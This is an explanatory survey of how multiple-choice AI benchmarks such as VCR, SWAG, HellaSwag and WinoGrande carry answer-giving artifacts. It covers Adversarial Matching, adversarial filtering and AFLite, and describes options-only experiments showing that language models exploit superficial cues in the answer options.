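Swapping the tags and pronouns lowered the models' scores by about 4 to 7 points. Masking one word lowered the scores of three of them by 14 or 15 points and B2T2's by more than 31. B2T2's score fell the most because the masked words were selected using a copy of that model.

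The swap reversed the cue, so that the distractors matched the question's tag and the right answer did not. A model that relied on tags alone would have fallen below chance. Losses of 4 to 7 points suggest that tags were one cue among several.

Some of the loss may not come from shortcuts. Any change in wording makes the test different from the training data, and Ye and Kovashka acknowledge that this alone lowers scores. When they trained B2T2 on rewritten questions, it scored 78.8% on the rewritten test, but its score on the original test fell from 68.5% to 67.0%. The rewriting had evidently created a new giveaway, since right answers now had pronouns where distractors had tags.

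They then trained B2T2 on the original wording with random words hidden from the answers, many at first and fewer later. The model gained 2.6 points on the swapped questions and 1.4 on the original set. The training data didn't include the swapped wording, so the gain on the swapped questions is some evidence that the earlier losses came partly from relying on too few words.

The swap can also change what a distractor claims. If a question is about person2, a careful reader can reject an option about where person1 is going. Once the option names person2, the reader has to check the picture. Ye and Kovashka assumed that this rarely matters because the distractors have little to do with the picture anyway. Where it does matter, the added difficulty is legitimate because it comes from having to look at the picture.

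The masking results are harder to interpret because VCR answers average fewer than eight words, and the masked word is sometimes essential, such as "restaurant" in an answer about not liking the restaurant. The twenty most frequently masked words, mostly pronouns, articles and other small words, account for 45% of the masks. The rest fall on less common words, many of which presumably carry the meaning.

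The program did mask person tags unusually often, 28% of the time they appeared, compared with about 13% for a word picked at random from an average answer. Ye and Kovashka also point to pronouns, but the program masked "he", "she" and "they" only 12% to 13% of the time, no more often than a random word.

R2C did better with just three words than with the full answers, but the program that selected the words knew which answer was right. It kept the words that did most to support the right answer and the words that did most to show that each distractor was wrong. The selection therefore gave away information about the right answer, which would explain how a model could do better with less text. The result does not show that three words are enough for a model that has to find them itself.

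### Where the matching tags come from

Ye and Kovashka attribute the overlap to the way people answer questions. When people are asked what person1 thinks of person2's dress, they tend to answer in a full sentence that repeats the names and the main noun. VCR's instructions encouraged this by requiring workers to mention tagged people or objects.

The random remapping of tags is another likely cause. Suppose the program replaced the tag in a borrowed answer with the person the question asks about half the time, and otherwise picked at random from five tags in the picture. A distractor with one tag would refer to that person 60% of the time, and all three distractors would do so in 22% of items. In the other 78%, a model could rule out at least one option because it is about someone else.

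These numbers are invented. The real effect should be smaller, because the relevance model received the remapped tags and should have scored candidates that matched the question higher, but it could not remove the difference completely.

On 3,657 questions about groups, the tag swap lowered the four models' scores by only 1.7 to 3.0 points. Ye and Kovashka suggest that workers wrote "they" rather than bother to list several people, both in right answers and in the answers that later became distractors. This fits both explanations, since an answer without tags has none for remapping to scramble. Both causes probably contribute: people put the question's tags into the right answer, and borrowing leaves the distractors with less suitable ones.

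Li and colleagues found less dependence on tags in their three models. Deleting the tags lowered scores by 5.7 to 6.9 points, but replacing each tag with a random one lowered them by less than 1 point. A model that relied on matching people should have lost more points. But models of this type usually receive a tag such as person1 as an ordinary word like "person", so exchanging one person for another may leave the text unchanged. The models would then have to use other words or the picture to find the right answer.

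Tags cannot be the only clue. In the dress example, the word "dress" would still identify the right answer if every option named the same two people.

### Picking the odd one out

A model may not even need the question if it can compare the four options with one another.

In a hypothetical dataset, half of the right answers are about feelings and half are about actions. Each right answer about feelings appears with three distractors about actions, and vice versa. If the program uses each answer as a distractor three times, the dataset is perfectly balanced, because every answer is right once and wrong three times. But a model can still score 100% without reading the question by picking the option that is unlike the other three.

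A model that looks at one option at a time could still do well here. If it always picks an option about feelings, it will get every question about feelings right and every question about actions wrong, and score 50%. VCR avoids this extreme case by sorting answers by question type before matching them to questions, but subtler differences can have a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues looked for such differences with a model that measures how close two sentences are in meaning. In VCR, the distractors for a question had an average similarity of 0.36 to one another but only 0.31 to the right answer. They also ranked other questions' right answers by their similarity to a given right answer, and even the thousandth had an average similarity of 0.34. The chosen distractors were therefore further from the right answer than many other answers in the dataset. Some of those answers would have been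 in other groups, so the matching program could not use them.

The distractors resemble one another even though VCR's program also penalised that similarity. One reason may be that the program selected all three using the same text-only relevance model. A question like "Why is person2 looking down?" gives such a model little information, so it may keep choosing the same kind of reply, whereas the person who wrote the right answer also had the picture.

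A difference of 0.05 is small, and an average does not show how many questions have an obvious odd one out. Wang and colleagues' more striking result is that RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, scored 51.84% on VCR when given only the options. After correction for guessing, that score is equivalent to answering 36% of the items correctly and guessing at random on the rest.

This is hard to reconcile with the VCR team's 27.6% for BERT on the same kind of test. RoBERTa is a stronger model, but that alone is unlikely to explain 24 points. The gap might come from how the models read the options. The VCR team's BERT scored each option separately, so it could not compare them. If RoBERTa read all four together, it could have picked the odd one out. The two teams may also have prepared the data differently. Until someone runs both models in both ways, VCR's near-chance result is best taken as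 evidence about single answers, not as proof that the four options together contain no clue.

### What happened when another team dropped the penalty

Dong, Qin and colleagues (2021) encountered a severe version of the problem in PMR, their dataset for *Premise-based Multimodal Reasoning*. Each item adds a premise, such as "person4 is very friendly", to a film still from VCR and asks which of four actions will follow. People wrote all four options for 15,360 items. To counter annotation artifacts, the team then created a second version of each item, using right answers from other items as the wrong options.

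VL-BERT, a model that takes both picture and text as input, answered every test item correctly when Dong and colleagues chose these distractors by VCR's method. They concluded that the distractors were easy to spot because the method put too much emphasis on making them different from the right answer.

VL-BERT scored only 75.8% on VCR itself, so the method does not always fail this badly. How well it works probably depends on how heavily the formula weighs similarity and on the kind of text. PMR's premises follow templates and many are very short, so a relevance model has little to match.

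The team dropped the similarity penalty and took the three most relevant actions for each premise. It kept the random remapping of tags and relied on a known flaw of that method to prevent second right answers. The team reasoned that putting the wrong person into a borrowed action would usually make the action conflict with the premise.

The new items were harder for models. Two sizes of VL-BERT scored 80.2% and 82.5% after training on them. People answered 43 of a sample of 50 correctly (86%), with a 95% margin of sampling error of about ten points. Some of the seven misses may have been items with two defensible answers, which the penalty is meant to prevent, but the sample is too small to tell how common such items are.

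The change did not remove every shortcut. A text-only BERT that saw just the four actions scored 41.9% on the new items, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This is probably because the program could use the same vague action as a distractor any number of times. VCR prevents this by fixing how often each answer is reused.

BERT's score fell to 23.2% when it could also read the premise, probably because the training went wrong. The same model had found clues in the actions, and it could have ignored the premise and still used them. The low score therefore doesn't show that the text contains no clues.

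### Where models stand on VCR

Models have since caught up with people on VCR. The leaderboard on *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, the benchmark's website, starts in November 2018 with R2C, which scored 65.1% at choosing answers. GPT-4 scored 73.5% in March 2023 after seeing four worked examples. The top and most recent entry, an anonymous system called OV-Grounding, scored 91.4% in July 2024, slightly above the human score of 91.0%. The leaderboard has no results for vision models released since then.

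*MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models on VCR's images and questions, but had them choose a rationale from the question alone. The models' scores of 65.3% to 73.8% are therefore not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

Counting shared words gets about 66% of the answers right, so a model with a score like 91.4% must be answering many questions in some other way. It may still be using the picture only to eliminate options that mention the wrong objects.

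Wang and colleagues' results for three models, which score 75.5% to 78.3% on VCR, suggest that stronger models depend less on overlap than simple matching rules do. Ye and Kovashka's swap of tags and pronouns cut the accuracy of the matching rules from 66.29% to 49.75%, but the three models lost only 3 to 4 points.

The team also selected about 2,700 questions for which models given partial input had not confidently picked the right answer, and for which right and wrong answers had similar numbers of matching words. The three full models lost less than 3 points on these questions. They had evidently learned to combine the question, picture and options in ways that the partial-input models could not, even though much of the ordinary test did not require it.

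## Generated wrong answers filtered against a classifier

Adversarial Matching can only reuse answers that people have already written, so it may not find a good distractor for a given question. Adversarial Filtering instead has a language model write far more wrong answers than each question needs. A program then selects the ones that a trained classifier fails to recognise as machine-written.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method to build *SWAG*, a benchmark of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption and the first words of the next, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the model picks one of four endings. The right ending comes from the video's real next caption. In this example, the woman sets her fingers on the keys.

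### The filtering loop

SWAG's wrong endings came from an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads and writes text word by word. It learned from books and then from video captions, and it wrote 1,023 different endings for each question. The team trained five copies on different parts of the data, so no copy had seen the real endings of the captions it was completing.

The program assigned nine of these endings to each question and then repeated four steps:

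1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test question, find generated endings that the classifier rates as less likely to be real than the real one. Replace two of them with unused candidates that it rates higher than the ones removed.
4. Start again with a new split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy levels off.

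The classifier never trains on the questions it is tested on, so it can succeed only by using patterns that recur across the dataset, which are the annotation artifacts the designers want to remove. Each round uses a new split between training and test questions, which makes the finished dataset hard for the classifier however it is split.

Suppose the café example were a SWAG question whose real ending is "shakes her head at the waiter," and the classifier gives that ending a score of 0.7. It gives 0.05 to "pours the waiter into the cup" and 0.8 to "tells him she has had enough." The program can replace the first wrong ending because it scored far below the real one. It keeps the second because it scored higher than the real one.

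But "tells him she has had enough" is a good ending. The classifier only estimates whether an ending is real or generated, and no step in the loop checks whether a generated ending is wrong. Generated endings that happen to be correct are therefore among the most likely to pass the filter, and people have to remove them afterwards.

For SWAG, crowd workers saw the real ending mixed with five filtered ones. They picked the best two and labelled endings as likely, unlikely or gibberish. They labelled a third of the generated endings likely and 9.1% gibberish. The team kept a question if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. They dropped generated endings that the worker had ranked best or called gibberish. After the first 1,000 questions, only one worker checked each question. On a sample of 100 finished questions, the majority vote of five workers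 was right 88% of the time.

### When right and wrong answers have different authors

The same people wrote VCR's right and wrong answers, but in SWAG's test questions, people wrote every right ending and a machine wrote every wrong one. A model that can recognise machine-written text can therefore answer them all without knowing anything about the situations they describe.

The filter removes only the traces of machine authorship that its own classifier can detect. SWAG's classifier combined four small networks that the team deliberately limited to style: the length and predictability of the text, the words used, short word sequences, and the order of common words and parts of speech. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance during filtering, but a better classifier might still have been able to tell machine-written answers from human ones.

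An early sign of trouble was that the best model that saw only the endings scored about 43%, where guessing would give 25%. A model would get the same score by solving 24% of the questions and guessing on the rest. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since the filter used only stylistic features, mostly from the second sentence. They took some comfort from the fact that people scored far higher than the best model with full input, which scored 59.2%.

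### How BERT solved SWAG

BERT soon closed almost all of that gap, scoring 86.7%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) trained and tested it on versions of SWAG with information removed. In the harshest version, BERT saw no context and the words of each ending were in random order.

| What BERT saw | Accuracy | Share s after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
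| Context and endings | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| Endings only | 74.8% | 66.4% |
| Endings only, words shuffled | 60.4% | 47.2% |

Even without the context or the word order, BERT did slightly better than the best earlier model had done with both. A model should not be able to reject an ending this easily from its unordered words if people need the context to recognise that it is wrong.

BERT was retrained for each version, so the table shows which clues were available but not how much the full model relied on them. A transfer test gives some evidence about that reliance. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 28%, barely above chance, on similar questions made from how-to articles. It should have done better if it had learned a general sense of what happens next, although those questions were also harder because their designers had filtered them against BERT.

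The failure could have come from the weak filter or the weak text generator. Zellers and colleagues tested this by rerunning the filtering loop with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, as the classifier. Accuracy never fell below roughly 75% with endings from SWAG's generator, but it fell below 30% with endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

A filter can only choose among the candidates it has. If all 1,023 endings for a question share a pattern left by the program that wrote them, the selected endings will have it too, and a stronger classifier will only detect it more reliably. GPT's endings were varied and humanlike enough that the filter could find some that BERT could not tell from real ones.

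### Building HellaSwag

The same team replaced SWAG with HellaSwag, using GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. HellaSwag has 70,000 questions, about 25,000 from video captions and 45,000 from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In one WikiHow question about driving, a wrong ending is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. It is fluent and on topic, but any driver can see that it is bad advice.

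The team tried WikiHow endings of different lengths. Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings give a classifier more information to use, but they also give people more chances to notice a mistake. The team chose two-sentence endings, which average 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 13 for the video captions.

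Before any human checking, BERT scored 25.5% on the video-caption half of the dataset, which is about chance, but people scored only 60%. On the WikiHow half, people scored 93.5%, but BERT was above chance at 41.1%. The low human score on the captions fits the weakness described above, since many of the short endings that BERT failed to rule out were plausible continuations.

Workers then reviewed the endings in several rounds. The team replaced any generated ending that a worker found realistic and kept the questions on which workers agreed most. This raised people's score on the caption questions to 94%, and BERT-Large's score doubled to 51.7%. Some of BERT-Large's increase may be due to longer training. Still, much of the difficulty that the filter had created for BERT seems to have come from endings that were not wrong.

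On the full test set, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. The other models scored lower than BERT-Large, but a filter built with one model may not work against later ones. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the time that reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours of computing on a single graphics card unless algorithms improved.

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested three models on HellaSwag without giving them any examples. Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed options and does not generate text, scored 95.5%, level with people less than a decade after the benchmark's release. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 94.9%, and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 82.9%.

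Developers still use HellaSwag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists it among its tests of language understanding and reasoning and reports a score of 88.0% for the largest model before its final training. The questions have been public since 2019, so any recent model may have trained on them. Deußer and colleagues advise caution about Jev's results on old English-language benchmarks because Jev did suspiciously well on the calculation questions in another such benchmark.

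### What an audit found in HellaSwag

The audit by Chizhov and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the questions. The prompt listed the possible faults and gave the intended answer, so the model did not have to solve the questions first.

It found grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of right answers, and in at least one distractor for 68.6% of questions. These figures exaggerate the difference, because each question has three distractors. If each distractor independently had a 24.1% chance of an error, 56% of questions would have at least one distractor with an error. The 68.6% figure implies an error rate of about 32% per distractor if errors are independent, or more if they cluster in the same questions, which is still higher than the rate for right answers.

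The 85.1% figure for implausible distractors includes questions with only one bad option. Gemini was told to look for endings that were garbled or nonsensical regardless of context. One example advises improving a car seat's colour by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. A model can eliminate that ending at once, but it may still have to choose among three sensible ones.

To check the labels, two people independently assessed 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each pair gave the same answer:

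| Fault | Share flagged by Gemini, full set | Gemini and person 1 | Gemini and person 2 | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language error in the right answer | 24.1% | 82% | 81% | 86% |
| Language error in a distractor | 68.6% | 72% | 69% | 73% |
| Implausible distractor | 85.1% | 79% | 47% | 40% |

For language errors, Gemini's labels matched each person's nearly as often as the two people's labels matched each other. For implausible distractors, the two people agreed less often than they would have by flipping coins. The published agreement statistics imply that one person flagged about 90 of the 100 questions and the other about 30, while Gemini flagged about 80. The 85.1% figure therefore depends heavily on how odd a sentence must be to count as nonsensical. By the standard of the person who flagged fewer questions, it might have been closer to 30%.

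The finding that 8.0% of questions have more than one correct option is even less reliable, because when Gemini and the two people listed the distractors that fitted just as well as the right answer, their lists hardly overlapped. Chizhov and colleagues also cite a 2023 blog post by Edwin Chen, which examined 300 HellaSwag questions and estimated that 36% contained errors.

Faulty distractors seem to make the questions easier. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, scored 64% on questions flagged for an implausible distractor and 62% overall. Most questions had this flag, so these figures imply a score of very roughly 50% on the rest. Part of that gap may come from the source of the text, because WikiHow questions were flagged more often and were also easier for the models.

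Removing the context is a stronger test of whether the distractors give the answer away. When the team did this, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Roughly 65% on average stayed the same when the team replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text.

An unchanged prediction does not prove that a model ignored the context. Qwen 2.5 32B, shown all four options together, scored 92% with the context and 70% without it. Even if its mistakes in the two conditions were unrelated, it would give the same answer 65% of the time, because it is usually right in both. It actually gave the same answer 70% of the time. For a strong model, accuracy without the context is therefore more informative, and here it was 70%, compared with 25% for guessing.

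Predictions that stay the same without the context are more informative about weak models. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% with the context and 47% without it. If its mistakes in the two conditions were unrelated, its answers would match 36% of the time, but they matched 69% of the time. The model evidently based much of its choice on the endings themselves.

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of commonsense reasoning, though they grant that it still carries some information about a model's abilities. The intended answer is nearly always the most plausible one, so better models tend to score higher. However, the score cannot distinguish knowing what happens next from recognising clumsy text written by a 2018 language model.

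### AFLite: removing whole questions

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) takes a finished dataset and deletes the questions that are too predictable. It generates no new answers, so it does not introduce a second author. It also takes less compute, because it does not retrain a large model in every round.

The program first has a language model turn each question, together with its options, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset and has each one predict the answers to the questions it did not train on. Each question i gets a predictability score:

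p(i) = correct predictions for question i / all predictions for question i

The program removes the questions with the highest scores and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when too few of the remaining questions score above a chosen threshold, or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain what this procedure approximates. The aim is to find the subset S of the data on which simple classifiers do worst on unseen questions. Their expected accuracy on S is the average predictability of its questions:

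R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ p(i)

where |S| is the number of questions in S and the sum runs over all of them. Finding the best subset would mean comparing an astronomical number of possibilities. Removing the questions that contribute most to the average is a practical substitute. It has to proceed in rounds because each deletion changes what the classifiers can learn from the rest.

The same researchers applied AFLite to SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "nobody" gave away contradictions. They compared the filtered set with a random sample of the same size, to rule out the loss of training data as the cause of any drop:

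| Accuracy on SNLI | All 550,000 training pairs | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa lost 30 points, far more than the smaller training set can explain. The hypothesis-only model lost more than 23 points, which suggests that AFLite removed many of the giveaways without using a list of words to look for.

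People also scored about 10 points lower on the filtered set. A question can be predictable because it contains a shortcut or because it is easy, and the program can't tell which. Its classifiers use embeddings of the whole question, so they may also succeed because the embeddings capture its meaning. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may delete genuinely easy examples. A lower score on the filtered set therefore doesn't prove that the original score was inflated.

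Better evidence comes from tests that do not share SNLI's artifacts. HANS contains sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on shared words and phrases. RoBERTa was more accurate on all three types of misleading pair when trained on a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs than when trained on all of SNLI, scoring 94.1% against 88.4%, 46.3% against 28.2% and 38.5% against 21.7%. On most of the other outside tests, the two models scored about the same. Filtering seems to have removed some real shortcuts, since training on a third of the data should not otherwise improve accuracy.

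### AFLite in WinoGrande

AFLite was first used to build WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with an ambiguous reference. WinoGrande is modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems. In a typical problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the task is to decide what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

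For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write such sentences in pairs, called twins. Both options are nouns or names from the sentence itself, so a model can't pick out the right one by its style. In a complete pair, each option is right once and wrong once, much as VCR's reuse rule fixes how often each answer is right. A model that doesn't use the word that differs between the twins will give the same answer to both and score 50%.

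Workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. The team used 6,000 of the approved questions to fine-tune RoBERTa, which produced the embeddings, and then discarded those questions, leaving 47,000. In each round, the program trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and had them predict the answers to the rest. In the first round, each classifier had 37,000 questions left to predict, so a typical question received about 50 predictions. The program then removed up to 500 questions with a predictability score of at least 0.75. After about 70 rounds, 12,282 questions remained.

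One deleted question was about a monkey that loved playing with balls and ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved gives the answer, the balls. Its twin, which replaces "exciting" with "dull", has the same weakness. A filter that counts individual words would have trouble finding this pattern, because it depends on how two parts of the sentence relate. Yet people presumably use the same clue, and it is debatable whether noticing that animals love what excites them is a shortcut or common sense.

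The deletions also left about a third of the remaining questions without their twins. For these questions, each option is no longer guaranteed to be right exactly once.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa was trained on the 9,248 training questions that remained after filtering, plus 31,000 that the filter had removed. Trained on the 9,248 alone, it did no better than chance, but about 10,000 questions from the combined set were enough to reach 74.7%. The removed questions evidently helped it on the test. They may have contained ordinary knowledge, or the test may still contain weaker forms of the patterns that AFLite was supposed to remove.

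WinoGrande resists the simplest partial-input tests. RoBERTa scored 50.0% when given only the words around the blank. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B fell from 58.9% to 49.8% when they removed the sentence. On HellaSwag, they found that the same model fell from 79.2% to 64.6% without the context. The WinoGrande result is partly due to the format, since two bare names offer almost no clues to the answer.

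WinoGrande also still separates current models better than HellaSwag does. Jev and Qwen3.8-27B are less than a point apart on HellaSwag, but on WinoGrande Deußer and colleagues report 91.4% for Jev and 76.3% for Qwen. Gemma-4-E4B scored 61.6%, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 81.5% for its largest model before final training. Jev's result is close to the human score, but it calls for the same caution because the test's questions have long been public.

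## What language models do when the question is hidden

The classifiers that exposed shortcuts in SNLI and Story Cloze were trained on thousands of labelled items, but large language models can beat random guessing from the options alone after seeing only a handful of examples. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) were the first to show this across several benchmarks, in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open models, including LLaMA-2 70B and Mixtral, 5 to 25 solved examples with the questions removed, followed by a new list of options to choose from. The items came from HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

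The baseline always chose the letter that was most often right, which scores about 25% with four options. The models clearly beat it in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, equivalent to solving 45% of the items and guessing on the rest. Differences in style between right and wrong answers probably helped, since HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks with machine-written wrong answers.

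The team then looked for the cause. The models might have memorised the tests, found cues in the options, or worked out what the question was.

### Had the models memorised the tests?

To test for memorization, Balepur and colleagues showed the models the question but made the options useless. They printed the right answer four times, left all four options blank, or left the options out. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well. The models beat the baseline in only one case, by a small margin.

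This test would miss a model that remembered the wording of the right answer but not its letter. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that memory is the main cause. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks in English and Chinese, leaving out chat models because these may refuse to answer when there is no question.

Cao and colleagues report that almost all the models kept more than half of their normal MMLU score without the question, but LLaMA-2 7B, which normally scores about 43%, could do that by guessing at random. More strikingly, InternLM-2.5 7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the context, compared with 89.2% with it.

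Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models had not simply memorised positions. Replacing the wrong options with ones from other questions made a large difference, with Qwen2 72B falling from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised particular sets of options. But the original wrong options also hint at the question and give a model something to compare the right answer with. Replacing them removes those clues, so scores should drop even if no model had seen the test before.

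Their other evidence came from deliberately training models on test items. After LLaMA-2 7B was trained on 15 MMLU subjects, its options-only accuracy on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. This shows that memorising items can produce high scores, but not that the released models had memorised them. Accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects left out of training, where memorised answers could not help, so the model had probably learned patterns that many MMLU items share. In a similar experiment with LLaMA-3 8B on a Chinese benchmark, accuracy on the subjects left out of training rose by only 2.4 points.

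Memorization may well contribute to the scores on old public tests, but it cannot fully explain them, because some cues appear even in tests that no model has seen.

### Judging one option or comparing all four

One such cue is how common an answer is. If a question about capitals offers Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a test-taker who always picks the most familiar name will choose Paris. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested this strategy on three sets of science questions, two of them from private university exams. For each question, a program searched Wikipedia for passages related to the options and assigned each passage to the option closest in meaning. Always choosing the option with the most passages scored up to 9 points above guessing.

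A model could judge the familiarity of each option on its own, but it would have to compare the options to find the odd one out. To separate these possibilities, *Artifacts or Abduction* showed models one option at a time and asked whether it was right or wrong. A model earned a full point for accepting only the right option and a quarter point for rejecting all four. If it accepted the right option and one other, it earned half a point, as if it had guessed between them.

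On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they were given all four options together, so comparing them must have helped. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. That fits the fact that HellaSwag's wrong endings were written by a machine, since a model can recognise clumsy machine-written text without comparing it to other options.

### Two ways to choose the soda can

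Comparing options can mean two different things. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about recycling whose right answer is a soda can and whose other options are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine.

A model that cannot see the question could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. This shortcut requires no knowledge of recycling, and it would stop working if one of the distractors were a juice carton.

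The model could also infer the hidden question from the four options. Styrofoam, motor oil and medicine do not break down naturally, so the question may well be about recycling, and a soda can is the item that people recycle. A model that answers this way uses the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

*Artifacts or Abduction* tested whether models can infer the hidden question from the options. Each model first wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, its accuracy was close to what it scored when simply given the options. To check whether the models were using the questions they had written, the team replaced those questions with random ones from the same test, and accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases.

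The researchers also read 100 of LLaMA-2's attempts on ARC, 50 successful and 50 unsuccessful. In 43 of the successes, one of the options answered the question the model had written. In 18 of those 43, the model's question meant the same as the real one, which was not true in any of the failures.

Inferring the question therefore explains some, but not most, of the successes. An inferred question that differs from the original seems of little use. When a person with access to Google answered the questions LLaMA-2 had inferred that did not match the originals but had an answer among the options, they scored 29.3%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

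### What reasoning models write down

LLaMA-2 had to be told to write a question. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning traces may show which method they choose on their own. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without reasoning, and with and without seeing the question.

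All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was hidden, compared with 25 (the paper's introduction gives 27) when it was shown. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer did little to raise its accuracy.

The researchers then read 180 traces from three models' options-only attempts on ARC. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns across the options and guessed what the question was. They also used superficial cues. In one trace, the model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list.

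On ARC, a trace that used a superficial cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, after allowing for the other strategies. On MMLU, superficial cues had no clear effect. When models guessed the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of successful ARC attempts and 9% of failed ones. The MMLU figures were 77% and 13%.

The gap between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence than it seems that inferring the question leads to the right answer, because choosing the right answer also makes a matching question more likely. Suppose a model picks the soda can because it is the only drink and then makes up a question to justify the choice. That question will probably be about recycling and count as a match. If the model had picked the motor oil, its made-up question would almost certainly not match.

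The two strategies can blend. In one trace, Gemini looked for the odd one out among the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium and found two candidates, since trees were the only renewable resource and aluminium the only metal. It chose trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" is a common school question. The search for the odd one out had led to a plausible question, which Gemini then used to choose between the candidates.

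A trace may also leave out what led the model to its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in several ways. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen. The team also altered the options of 42 questions, for instance by repeating the right answer or inserting "banana" among statements about ecology, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. But these changes were obvious, and a model that notices them might still not mention, or not be able to report, that a slightly longer option swayed it. The researchers treat the traces as only soft evidence.

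An experiment on one item gives more direct evidence of a superficial cue. The question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini chose the car engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

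### Why training finds more than prompting

All these models had to guess which cues would work, but a model can learn the cues if it is trained on a benchmark's options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They used the benchmark's training questions if it had any. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

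The table shows results on questions left out of training. TruthfulQA v2 consists of two-option questions about common misconceptions. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU to which a language model added distractors. MMMU-Pro, described earlier, is a set of exam questions about images.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy on options alone | Share s after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
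| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when the researchers prompted it without training. One of the benchmark's questions, about a change in entropy, suggests why. Nine of its ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the correct one is a bare 0. A model that hasn't trained on the benchmark may detect that the 0 looks different, but it has no basis for predicting whether such answers are usually right in MMLU-Pro or usually decoys. A model that has trained on thousands of the benchmark's items can learn which is more common. It can also learn cues that nobody would think to look for, and how much weight to give each one.

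Even a trained model may not find everything. Suppose that 60% of a test's right answers are long, that only 30% of its wrong answers are, and that they differ in no other way. Someone who sees a single option, equally likely to be right or wrong, can call the long ones right and the short ones wrong, and will be correct 65% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy at this task is

(1 + d)/2

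where d is the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that have any given feature or combination of features. In this example d is 0.3. A classifier that fails to pick up on length will score 50%, although the cue is still there. The score of any one classifier is therefore a lower bound on how well the options can be told apart.

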